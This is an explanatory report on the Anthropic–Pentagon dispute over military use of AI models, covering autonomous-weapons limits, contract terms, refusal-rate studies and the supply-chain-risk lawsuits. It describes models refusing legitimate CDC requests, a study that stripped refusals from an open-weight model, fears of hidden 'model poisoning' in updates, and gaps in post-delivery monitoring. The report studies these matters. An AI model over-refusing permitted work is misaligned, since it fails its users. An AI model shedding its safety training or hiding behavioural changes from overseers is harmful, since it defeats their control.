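Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill without supervision. In an email to Michael on 15 January, Amodei wrote that the company had based its proposed limits on its knowledge of "how these particular models behave", including their "edge cases, and failure modes". In a public statement in February, he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and offered joint research to make them more reliable.

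Language models can give confident answers that are wrong, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California listed this tendency among the undisputed facts of the case. The court added that the risk grows when a model acts with little or no human supervision. An office worker may notice a wrong answer before it does harm, but no one has that chance when a weapon acts on the answer directly. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistake, so a decoy that fools one drone could fool many others running that model.

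Ray Ramos, who led an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, accepts in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) that autonomous weapons may work at sea or at high altitude, where there is little clutter. He doubts that more data will make them fit for close combat on the ground, where a child crouching by a road may be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. He thinks AI should inform decisions to use force there but never make them.

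Ramos's own experience complicates the case for a human decision. In 2009 his snipers, his machine-gun team and intercepted enemy radio all indicated the same location. He authorised fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. People make terrible mistakes too, and a machine that made fewer would save lives. The case for a human decision is therefore strongest where there is no good evidence that the machine does better, which was Anthropic's point about Claude.

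Hegseth hardly disputed the technical claim and instead addressed who decides. At the meeting on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Department. Other suppliers' silence is poor evidence that their models are reliable, especially as OpenAI announced a red line on the same subject four days later.

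A better argument for the Department is that its own directive requires every autonomous weapon to go through realistic testing against an enemy who adapts. An unreliable model should fail those tests before it reaches the field, which would make a supplier's ban unnecessary. The Department can also test a model in the actual weapon, which Anthropic can't do.

But this answer depends on the testers. The office that oversees operational testing faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut, according to the Arms Control Association. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office in charge of the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February. Open-ended models are also harder to test than a missile seeker with one task, because testers can't list every situation the model might face. Anthropic's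 argument will weaken as models improve, but the Department needs test results to show that they have improved enough, and it has published none for this use.

In March, six senators asked companies including OpenAI, AWS and xAI for such evidence (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). Their letters asked whether anyone had trained or tested the models for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight, and whether the contracts required a human "on the loop", meaning someone who supervises the weapon and can intervene.

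### Does cloud-only supply rule out autonomous weapons?

OpenAI argues that supplying its models only through the cloud keeps them out of fully autonomous weapons. That argument works only if such weapons need "edge deployment", where the model runs on the device itself.

Supplying OpenAI's models only through the cloud keeps them off the onboard computers of many weapons that militaries want most. A drone that must keep hunting after the enemy jams its radio can't depend on a distant data centre, and fast weapons, such as interceptors, can't wait for a reply from one. The Department could still put a small enough open-weight model from another supplier on a drone.

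But the directive's definition depends on whether a weapon can select and engage targets without an operator, regardless of where the computer is. For example, a drone could send video over a data link to a classified data centre, where a model identifies a vehicle as hostile and sends back an order to strike. With no person involved, this would be an autonomous weapon system even though the model runs entirely in the cloud.

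The arrangement is technically plausible. American crews have flown armed drones from the other side of the world for more than two decades, using satellites to relay video and commands. A signal through a high-orbit satellite takes about a quarter of a second each way, and a large model may need several more seconds to respond. That delay is too long for a dogfight but acceptable for a drone circling a parked truck, and simple onboard software could handle the final approach. Jamming would defeat the arrangement, but the US has carried out many strikes where the enemy had little ability to jam signals.

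In a second case, an engineer asks a cloud model to write the program that lets a drone recognise and attack radar vehicles. Other engineers test the code and load it onto the drone, which doesn't carry the model and never contacts OpenAI's system. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Department's procedures for software that AI helps to write took effect on 8 September. It isn't publicly known whether any such code has gone into a weapon.

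In the first case, the model does "independently direct" an autonomous weapon, so the clause in OpenAI's contract applies if some rule requires human control. In the second, the drone's own program directs the attack, so the clause probably doesn't apply, although its next sentence requires testing in line with the directive. OpenAI's stated red line, against using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", probably doesn't cover the second case either.

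OpenAI also relies on its safety stack, its cleared staff and existing law. Its classifiers might detect the video feed in the first case. They would have more trouble with the second case, because code that recognises vehicles has many harmless uses. Supplying models only through the cloud does restrict their use, but OpenAI overstates the effect when it says that use in autonomous weapons "cannot happen".

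### Two hundred targets in an hour

During an air campaign, a language model reads the day's intelligence and gives an officer 200 proposed targets, each with a photograph, three lines of reasoning and an estimate of civilian harm. The officer approves all of them within an hour, spending an average of at most 18 seconds on each.

In that time a person can read the three lines, glance at the photograph and click. Opening the original reports or asking a colleague would take longer. At five minutes per target, one officer would need 16 hours and 40 minutes to review the same list, and finishing within the hour would take 17 officers.

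No real error rate is public, but suppose that 3% of the proposals are wrong. The list then contains six mistakes, and the officer has to find them among 194 sound proposals that look much the same. People tend to stop checking a machine after repeatedly watching it succeed. The officer also sees only what the model included, so if it misread a report, the summary on the screen will support the mistake. Ramos had this problem without any AI, because all his information agreed and led him to the wrong place.

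Eighteen seconds per target could still be enough if analysts had already studied each site for months and the officer was only confirming that nothing had changed. It could also be enough if the targets were 200 tanks in one formation in an empty desert. So little time per target is a warning sign, but an investigator would also want to know who checked the targets before they reached the screen and how many the officer had rejected on other days.

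The law of war requires the officer and the commander to do what is feasible to verify the targets. In a planned campaign they could have used more staff or a shorter list, so 18 seconds with no earlier checks would be very hard to defend. If missiles were about to launch from those sites, 18 seconds might be all the time they had.

Directive 3000.09 is easier to satisfy. An operator selected every target, so the weapons are semi-autonomous and exempt from the senior review. The directive requires "appropriate" human judgement but sets no minimum time for it. The Senate committee's draft wouldn't set one either, but it would require records of targeting data and logic, which would let an investigator reconstruct what the officer saw.

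The contracts give different answers:

| Company | Words that apply | Does the officer's approval satisfy them? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No independent direction of autonomous weapons, and no taking over of high-stakes decisions that require human approval | Probably, because a person formally approved each strike |
| Google (reported) | "Should not be used for" autonomous weapons, including target selection, without "appropriate human oversight and control" | Open to dispute, because someone must judge whether 18 seconds is "appropriate" |
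| Anthropic (earlier terms) | No lethal autonomous warfare | Probably, unless the approval was a pure formality |
| SpaceX, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle | "Lawful operational use" | Only the law of war applies, as far as is publicly known |

OpenAI could best argue that the model had in effect "assumed" the decision, the term in its clause on high-stakes decisions, because the officer could not have made a real one. The Department would answer that the clause requires approval and the officer gave it. Google's reported wording is the most useful here because it mentions target selection and covers the quality of the oversight. But because its verb is so weak and there is a no-veto clause, the Department's view of what is "appropriate" would probably prevail.

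These answers would change if the software launched each strike automatically unless the officer objected within 18 seconds. The officer would have the same time and information, but a moment's distraction would lead to an attack instead of a delay. The system would also become an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and because it attacks instead of defending, it would need the senior review unless the Deputy Secretary waived that review. Anthropic's earlier terms would very likely prohibit the system. OpenAI's terms would prohibit it only if some law or policy "requires human control" of such strikes, and the directive allows supervised autonomous weapons once the three officials have approved them.

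## What a company can see and stop after delivery

When a developer sells access to a model over the internet, it usually controls the service that runs the model, so it can check requests, block a user or change the model quickly. On a classified network, the government or a contractor controls the computers. A supplier that wants to enforce a limit there needs a way to learn of a breach and the power to act on it.

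The table shows who holds the main tools for seeing and stopping use of a model after delivery in the two best-documented deployments. The entries for Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security users, come from facts that the US District Court for the Northern District of California treated as undisputed in August. The entries for OpenAI come from the company's own post about its agreement.

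| Layer | What it does | Claude Gov | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches the model to decline some requests | Anthropic, before delivery | OpenAI, before delivery |
| Filters and classifiers | Separate software that checks requests and answers | A monitor scores prompts for risk but cannot block anything | OpenAI says it runs and updates them |
| Logs | Record what users asked and what the model answered | Anthropic cannot see prompts or risk scores | Not public |
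| Cleared staff | Company employees who may work on the secret system | Anthropic has a Top Secret facility clearance but no view of use | Engineers help users; OpenAI also promises safety researchers |
| Updates | Replace or change the model | Anthropic trains new versions; the Department decides when to deploy them | OpenAI says it updates classifiers; terms for new models are not public |
| Termination | Ends the supply | Anthropic cannot shut down a delivered model | OpenAI says it could end the agreement after a breach |

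### Training and filters

Training is the only safeguard that stays with the model after delivery. A developer trains a model to decline certain requests, and that tendency becomes part of its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. It therefore works on a closed network even if nobody from the company is watching. But the model can assess a request only from the information it is given. If an officer pastes in a list of phones and asks who owns them, the model may be unable to determine whether the list came from a court order or a data broker.

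Filters and classifiers are separate programs that check what goes into the model or comes out of it. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which gives each prompt a risk score that Anthropic can't see and can't affect the model's behaviour. If a user asked Claude Gov for something Anthropic's usage policy prohibits, and the model's training didn't make it refuse, the monitor might record a high score while the user got a full answer. The score would be useful only if someone in the Department read it.

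OpenAI presents its arrangement as stronger. It wrote in February that other developers had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" and relied mainly on usage policies. The court's later findings partly support this for Claude Gov, whose usage policy was "a purely contractual limit", although Anthropic still trained the model for safety. OpenAI says it runs its own safety stack and that this will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

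For independent verification, a classifier's warnings would have to reach someone at OpenAI with the right clearance, and that person would need permission to tell the executives who could act on them. OpenAI has not explained publicly how this would work. Some breaches would also leave no trace in the text. A classifier might detect that an officer had asked for 200 targets, but not whether anyone had checked them properly before the strikes.

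Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* asks how the administration could reject Anthropic's restrictions and then accept the same ones with "even stronger tools for enforcement". Part of the answer is that the restrictions weren't quite the same. OpenAI's contract ties its limits more closely to existing law, so a classifier that enforces them should block little that the Department considers legal. OpenAI's tools may also be weaker than its post suggests. The blacked-out oversight section of its contract might show whether they are.

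Google must reportedly adjust its safety settings on request, a duty Axios contrasted with OpenAI's terms. A filter designed for the public might block an analyst who wants a summary of a captured bomb-making manual, and it would make sense for Google to loosen it. But the same duty could apply to a filter that stopped an officer from profiling protesters, if the government's lawyers thought the profiling was legal. The reported wording leaves unclear whether Google could refuse a particular request, or whether "safety settings" include the model's training. OpenAI has announced no such duty, but it also wants to keep its customer, so the two companies may differ less in practice.

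### Logs and company staff

Logs would be the best evidence of a pattern. One search for an American's name may be routine, but ten thousand from one office would be hard to explain. Anthropic can't look for such patterns because it can't view the Department's prompts. OpenAI says its classifiers process the Department's requests, but it hasn't said who keeps the records or whether its staff may read them.

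A developer may still learn informally how its model was used. According to a declaration by Michael, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in an operation while talking to a software vendor that supported the operation. The court found that the record did not show whether the executive was worried about law, morality or the model's competence. Michael identified no step Anthropic took to stop the use, and Amodei told the Department that the company had no objection to it. Michael nevertheless cited the questioning in the memo that justified calling Anthropic a supply chain risk. Other suppliers will have noticed that asking about an operation can be used against them.

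Anthropic didn't know how the Department was using its product, even though the Department had granted it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. A clearance makes a company eligible to handle secrets, but it doesn't entitle the company to see what a customer does with its product.

Biddle found that the contract allows OpenAI's engineers into combatant commands, where they will be closer to the users. An engineer who helps an intelligence unit set up a search may well see what the unit is searching for. But engineers see only the offices they visit, and they are there to make the system work. They also can't discuss classified details with colleagues who lack clearance or a need to know.

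OpenAI also promises to have cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop", and says they will "help improve systems over time". In military usage, "in the loop" often suggests a person who approves each action, but OpenAI's description sounds more like periodic review. Such review could catch a recurring problem but would rarely stop a particular request. A few researchers could not read every prompt from a large military organisation.

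### Updates and termination

Once delivered, a Claude model doesn't learn from its users or change by itself, and Anthropic can't "access, alter, or shut down" it. Anthropic told the federal appeals court in Washington in April that it had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reports that at a California hearing in March, the government's lawyer did not dispute that Anthropic lacked such control, but argued that the company might tamper with future updates. The appeals court later upheld the Department's other designation of Anthropic, but on the ground that the Secretary had acted within his authority, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

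Anthropic can update Claude only by training a new model to replace the old one. Cloud companies and the Department then test the new model with prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its behaviour with that of other models and people. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests. If Anthropic made the next version more cautious, the Department could reject it and keep the old one.

Anthropic could still withhold new versions. This wouldn't stop any current use, including one that breached the agreement, but it would put pressure on the Department over months as its model fell behind newer ones. A model that was among the best in March 2025, when the Department began using Claude Gov, was far behind by the end of 2026.

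OpenAI's account implies much faster control. If the company can update its classifiers on the classified network, it could start blocking a type of request without replacing the model. Michael warned in his memo that a supplier might "alter the behavior of the model" in the middle of an operation, and this power would be closer to that danger than anything Anthropic had. The Department may trust OpenAI more than it trusted Anthropic, or it may have kept the right to approve each change to the classifiers, in which case OpenAI doesn't have "full" discretion over its safety stack. The published clauses don't show which is true.

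A company can end a contract, but if it can't reach the model, it has to rely on the customer to delete the copy. OpenAI may rely less on the customer if it really operates the service itself.

The government also showed in February that it may resist a supplier's departure. Hegseth told Anthropic that he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies to serve national defence. When he excluded the company three days later, he declared that it would keep providing its services for up to six months. President Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during that period. The threats were never tested, because Amodei had already offered to help with the move. But a supplier that wanted to leave during a war, over a breach that the Department denied, would have to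 expect similar resistance.

Even a customer that wants to replace a model needs time to do it. Maven had switched from Claude months before September, Vincent reports, but about a tenth of the classified work still had not switched six months after the order to remove Claude. If a supplier gave notice because of one office's misconduct, that office might therefore keep using the model for months.

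### Open-weight models

A developer that releases an open-weight model gives up the ability to see or stop how it is used. Users don't have to send the developer any record of what they do, and they can leave out its filters and retrain the model. The developer can't switch the model off. A licence may still prohibit certain uses, but the developer would depend on the customer's word, as Anthropic did.

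Claude Gov and an open-weight model are thus more alike on a classified network than on the internet, since neither developer can see the prompts. The main difference is that Anthropic decides what Claude Gov learns, and nothing in the court's account suggests that the Department can retrain it. By contrast, users can undo an open-weight model's safety training. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) altered a military model built on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b so that it answered most of the requests it had previously refused.

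That experiment also shows a limit to OpenAI's assurances. The company's safety stack protects models that it runs itself, but it can't protect gpt-oss, because the model's files are public and the Department could run it without OpenAI's help.

It isn't publicly known which products NVIDIA and Reflection, the two open-weight developers on the May list, will supply to the classified networks. NVIDIA develops the open-weight Nemotron models but also sells chips and software, so its agreement could cover any of these. If the two companies deliver open weights, any limits on use in their contracts will depend entirely on the Department's compliance, and the Department will have models that no supplier can change or withdraw.

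### The "minimal refusal rates" dispute

The papers released to The Intercept included a version of P00003, the modification that OpenAI accepted in a separate document on 6 February. This version listed the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables. It defined them as models that are designed for national security and "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and the released text was not marked as a draft.

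The Intercept asked the Justice Department lawyer who represented the Pentagon in the records lawsuit whether this was the final agreement. The lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Department needed time to investigate.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an earlier draft. He said the Department had proposed the phrase and agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it. Trevor Tiedeman, an official in Michael's office, also suggested that the document might be a draft. He promised to explain how it was released, then stopped answering. Some days later, the government's lawyer wrote that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date. The correct version does not appear to have become public.

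OpenAI's account is plausible. Officials sometimes release the wrong file, and the company's denial is so definite that the real contract would quickly disprove it if it were false. But the lawyer's first answer is evidence against OpenAI's account, and the one document that could settle the matter is still missing.

The Department's denial is narrower. Its spokesperson said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". That could be true even if the signed P00003 contained the phrase, because a newer version of the agreement followed on 27 February. The newer version has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out the text under it.

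Nobody disputes that the Department asked for a model with "minimal refusal". Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now scientist, thinks the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". That is possible, but it could also describe a model trained to treat an army engineer's questions about explosives as normal and still decline to list a senator's associates. OpenAI could supply a model with that kind of low refusal rate without breaking its promise not to supply "guardrails off" models.

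Some reduction in refusals is unavoidable if the military is to use these models for targeting. The Intercept asked the public version of ChatGPT to help prioritise drone strikes, and it declined to do so against "specific enemy combatants". That model would be useless to an officer planning a lawful strike.

### How often models refuse military requests

The best-known example of a harmful refusal in government comes from outside the military. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The court didn't describe the prompts, but a public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous germs, and a model built for the public may mistake such questions for an attempt to make a weapon. An email in the court record calls the problem "almost resolved", so the fix evidently took some time.

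The CDC case supports matching the model to the user, which is part of the reason Claude Gov exists. It also shows that customers can be hurt when a developer can't see what its model is doing. Anthropic could help only after it "became aware of the issue". On a classified network, Anthropic would see neither refusals nor misuse, so someone in the military would have to report the problem, perhaps after removing secret details.

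Two recent studies tried to measure how often models refuse military users, and their results seem to conflict. In one, FitzGerald and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military models, tested 31 public models on 221 realistic questions that a model might classify as unsafe. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the special forces, wrote the questions. Software searched the answers for phrases such as "I can't", and another AI model then judged whether each flagged answer was a refusal, an evasion or an admission of ignorance. Refusal rates ranged from 25.8% for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The results below are for models from companies involved in the classified agreements or the dispute.

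| Model | Developer | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 42.4% | 54.6% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 42.1% | 45.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Anthropic | 39.2% | 45.1% |
| Nemotron Nano 30B | NVIDIA | 24.7% | 66.8% |
| GPT 5.2 | OpenAI | 4.2% | 95.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | Amazon | 1.8% | 98.2% |

The remaining responses were evasive or blank, or stated that the model lacked the information. The blanks probably came from filters rather than the model itself. Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned nothing for 12.8% of the questions. FitzGerald and colleagues expect that a supplier could fairly easily remove such filters for a military customer, whereas refusals learned in training are harder to change.

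The veterans chose questions they expected models to refuse, so the figures don't mean that GPT 5.2 would decline 95% of a soldier's requests. Most office work would not prompt a refusal. The test also used public models, which newer ones have since overtaken, rather than the versions suppliers prepare for the government. EdgeRunner has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models serve soldiers badly. Its test questions are private, although US military staff may ask to audit them.

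*ARMOR 2025*, a Virginia Tech study by Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026), found that none of the 21 models it tested refused more than 1.7% of 519 multiple-choice questions based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the military's ethics regulation. One question concerns an attack expected to kill 15 civilians, and the correct answer is that it may go ahead only if that harm isn't excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. The best models answered 95.4% of the questions correctly and the weakest 81.1%.

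The two studies used different kinds of requests. Johns and colleagues mostly asked what a rule says, and they had checked their questions to avoid violent content that might set off a filter. The veterans wrote requests that a soldier might make on the job. This difference can affect how a model compares with others. DeepSeek R1 refused less than any other public model in the EdgeRunner test, but it was among the less stable models in the Virginia Tech test, with refusals in nine of the twelve categories. A supplier that quotes a single "refusal rate" for its military model therefore tells the customer very little.

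### Refusing too much and too little

Neither study measured whether a model refuses requests it should refuse. FitzGerald and colleagues set out to collect legitimate questions, and they argue for "zero refusals" in military models. Johns and colleagues count every refusal as a failure, which makes sense for their questions about rules. A model that helped with anything, including an illegal search for an officer's former wife, could get a perfect refusal score on both tests.

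An invented example shows why this omission matters. Suppose an office sends a model 10,000 requests, ten of them improper. A cautious model refuses nine of the improper requests and 5% of the legitimate ones, or about 500. A permissive model refuses only 0.1% of the legitimate requests, or about ten, but it also refuses only two of the improper ones, so it answers seven more of them than the cautious model does. The staff will complain about the 500 refusals within days, but they may never hear about the seven extra answers, because the people harmed don't know that a model was involved.

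The Department has good reason to dislike the 500 refusals. A refusal during a rocket attack could lead to deaths, and even in an office, people learn to avoid the system or disguise what they are asking. Johns and colleagues add that even rare refusals can do damage if they cluster around serious questions, such as when troops may open fire or how they must treat prisoners.

Refusal by subordinates is one of the military's own safeguards. Service members must disobey clearly illegal orders, and a surveillance programme that needs a hundred analysts gives each of them the chance to object or tell an inspector. A model that does their work and rarely refuses removes most of those chances. The developer can't provide a similar check if it can't see the prompts.

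A better test would pair each legitimate request with a similar-looking improper one. For example, testers might ask a model to trace the contacts of a suspected foreign agent, and then those of a journalist who had criticised a general. The Department could run this test before it accepts a model and give the results to the supplier without revealing any real operation. The supplier could then correct needless refusals without simply making the model more obedient.

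## When a supplier's restrictions count as a supply chain risk

After Anthropic refused to drop its two limits, Hegseth invoked two procurement laws on 3 March 2026, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, to exclude the company as a supply chain risk, although the Department could have just stopped using Claude. Both laws grew out of fears about tampered technology, such as hidden code in foreign equipment, whereas Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. One court has ruled against the Department and another for it. The outcome matters to any supplier on the May list that wants to put conditions on its product.

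### The two statutes

Congress passed the law that became § 3252 in 2010, out of concern that a globalised technology industry had left military systems open to attack. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it or "otherwise subvert" it, in order to spy on it or degrade it. National security systems include those used for intelligence, for commanding forces and inside weapons. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the Department's 2012 instructions attributed the danger to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

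Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which followed alarm about Russian antivirus software and Chinese telecoms equipment in government offices. The section defines supply chain risk more broadly than the older law does. The risk may come from "any person", and the list of harmful acts ends with "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert".

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
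|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Secretary of Defense and the secretaries of the military departments | The head of any federal agency, for that agency's purchases |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Last act in the definition | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Products it reaches | Technology for national security systems | Information and telecoms technology generally |
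| Supplier's chance to respond beforehand | The statute requires none | Notice and 30 days to respond, except in urgent cases |
| Where a supplier can sue | Federal district court | The D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | The court struck down the designation on 27 August | The court upheld the exclusion on 25 September |

Both laws require the official to find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Section 3252 also requires the Secretary to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they wouldn't work.

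Hegseth skipped the advance notice that § 4713 normally requires, using the statute's exception for urgent cases. In an April order, the D.C. Circuit listed what counts as urgent among the case's "novel and difficult questions" (NTD, *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*). A supplier has 60 days from notice to petition that court (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed its petition on 9 March. After the Department reaffirmed its decision on 3 June, the company filed a second petition (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*), and the court joined the two.

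### Declining to buy, excluding and compelling

An agency that dislikes a supplier's terms can decline to buy without finding that the supplier is dangerous, and other agencies and contractors can still deal with the company. Ending an existing contract is nearly as simple under standard procurement rules, which let the government terminate for its own convenience and pay for the work done. Those rules don't cover prototype agreements.

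A designation also bars the supplier from working as a subcontractor, and it includes an official finding that the company endangers national security. The Department's best practical reason for using a designation is its effect on subcontracting. The military got Claude largely through Palantir and other partners, so cancelling Anthropic's own agreement would not have removed the model from their products. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, responded that the Department had not given this reason at the time, and that ordinary debarment rules also restrict subcontracts. Debarment doesn't fit this situation well, because it is normally used to punish misconduct such as fraud. But the Department could also have told its contractors, one contract at a time, to stop supplying Claude.

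That would have taken longer, and the government has defended the designation partly by citing the need for speed. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the D.C. Circuit in May that the Department had to act quickly. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that a customer who distrusts a model can decide not to do business with its maker. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* also contrasts the designation with simply winding down the relationship.

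As an alternative to the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The 1950 law lets the president make companies accept defence orders and fill them before other work. It probably wouldn't have got him an unrestricted model. The regulations implementing it let a company reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet the company's regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. Hegseth never invoked the Act, so this argument wasn't tested.

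The orders of 27 February went further than any of these measures. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, including agencies with no role in defence. Hegseth wrote that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, that barred a firm selling boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. The Department later conceded in court that no statute authorised such a ban, but had not withdrawn the order by late August.

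### The Michael memorandum

The Department's entire risk analysis is a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the result. Michael was also the Department's negotiator with Anthropic. The Department's regulations assign risk assessments under § 3252 to a different official, the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael told the court that reorganisations in 2025 had moved the job to his office.

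According to the memo, the risk grew in stages. Anthropic first insisted on terms stricter than the law, then demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Michael later traced the claim about an approval role to the disputed meeting of 4 December about exceptions to the red lines. In the final weeks, according to the memo, Anthropic used the talks for publicity and became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and finally its leaders questioned how the military was using Claude during active operations.

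That last complaint refers to the executive who had asked a software vendor about Claude's part in an operation. A commander might well hear such a question as the start of an objection, but Michael himself wrote that the existing terms "clearly permitted" the use, so neither red line had blocked it. Anthropic says it never objected, and Amodei said publicly that it had never tried to limit use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner".

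The Department dropped the memo's main technical claim during the lawsuit. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation, which the company can't do to a model it has delivered. He repeated the warning in a court declaration on 17 March, but in his next one, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, the Department's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might hide a harmful change in a future version, which they called "model poisoning".

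This fear has some basis, because tests can miss a well-hidden change. But it applies to every developer, and the Department conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was that the Department didn't trust the company.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin blocked the measures with a preliminary injunction on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Much of the ruling concerns retaliation. The First Amendment bars officials from punishing protected speech, and Lin held that Anthropic's public arguments about surveillance and weapons were protected even though they arose from contract talks.

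She found that this speech was a substantial reason for the measures. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" in his post, and Michael complained in his memo about the company's statements to the press. Anthropic had also worked under the same two limits for two years, during which the Department gave it a Top Secret clearance and recorded no supply chain concern.

The government could still have won by showing that it would have treated a company that refused without speaking publicly the same way. Its best evidence is that on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public statement, Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk unless it accepted the Department's contract term. Lin was not persuaded, because the dispute had been in the news since January and the record contained no mention of such a risk before then.

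The Department's lawyers had written that it feared secret changes to the model whatever the contract said. She also took this as a concession that signing on 27 February would not have protected Anthropic. This is a weakness in the Department's case, but the ultimatum is still hard to explain if the dispute was mainly about speech.

Lin's second constitutional ground was due process. She held that the Department owed Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before it labeled the company a danger and took away its right to compete for federal work. She relied heavily on a decision that the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Department had listed as a "Chinese military company". A hearing would have helped, because Anthropic could have corrected the mistake about its access to delivered models. The Department could have postponed the hearing in a real emergency,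 but it offered no evidence of one. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the Department had contradicted itself by barring other contractors from using Claude while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months.

Lin read § 3252 as directed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". In her view, a supplier doesn't become an adversary by asking questions or insisting on a contract term. The paperwork was also deficient because nothing in it showed that the Department had weighed milder measures, and Hegseth's six identical letters to congressional committees discussed none.

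The US District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that the stated reasons looked like a pretext. One sign was Michael's email about being "very close" to a deal, sent the day after the designation. Another was the government's later work with Anthropic on Mythos, a model the company announced in April for defensive cybersecurity. News reports in the court record described the National Security Agency deploying it. Officials would be unlikely to seek such help from a company they expected to sabotage them.

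Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she dismissed claims against agencies that had taken no final action. Her injunction doesn't require the Department to keep any contract with the company.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

The D.C. Circuit reviewed the exclusion under § 4713. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas said the government would still face an unpredictable model even setting aside the fear of a real-time "kill switch". Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September, Katsas and Rao ruled for the Department in an opinion by Katsas. Bot Mutiny reports that they found "ample support" for the Department's conclusion that continuing to integrate Claude posed a risk the statute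 covers.

Anthropic had argued that the statute concerns hostile states and other bad actors. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis by a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, describes the majority's answer. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires a bad motive. The majority focused on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On this reading, a developer that makes its product unavailable for certain lawful tasks can be a supply chain risk even if it does so openly and for reasons of conscience.

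Since Anthropic can't alter a delivered model, the risk must lie mainly in later versions. The Department would need new models to keep up, and Anthropic, which would train them, could build its red lines into their behaviour. Swingle told the judges there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". The Department can test a new version and reject it, which reduces the danger of a surprise, but it would still depend on Anthropic for the next one. The majority left it to the Secretary to weigh such risks, reasoning that judges owe the Department "more deference" on national security.

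The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It attributed the designation to the company's refusal of contract terms rather than its speech, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Hegseth's ultimatum supports that view.

The wording of § 4713 partly supports the majority. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the listed acts, which suggests that the others can happen without malice. It also wrote "any person" instead of "an adversary", the term in the older law. But courts often read a catch-all phrase in light of the words before it, and "otherwise manipulate" comes after sabotage and malicious code. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to different threats.

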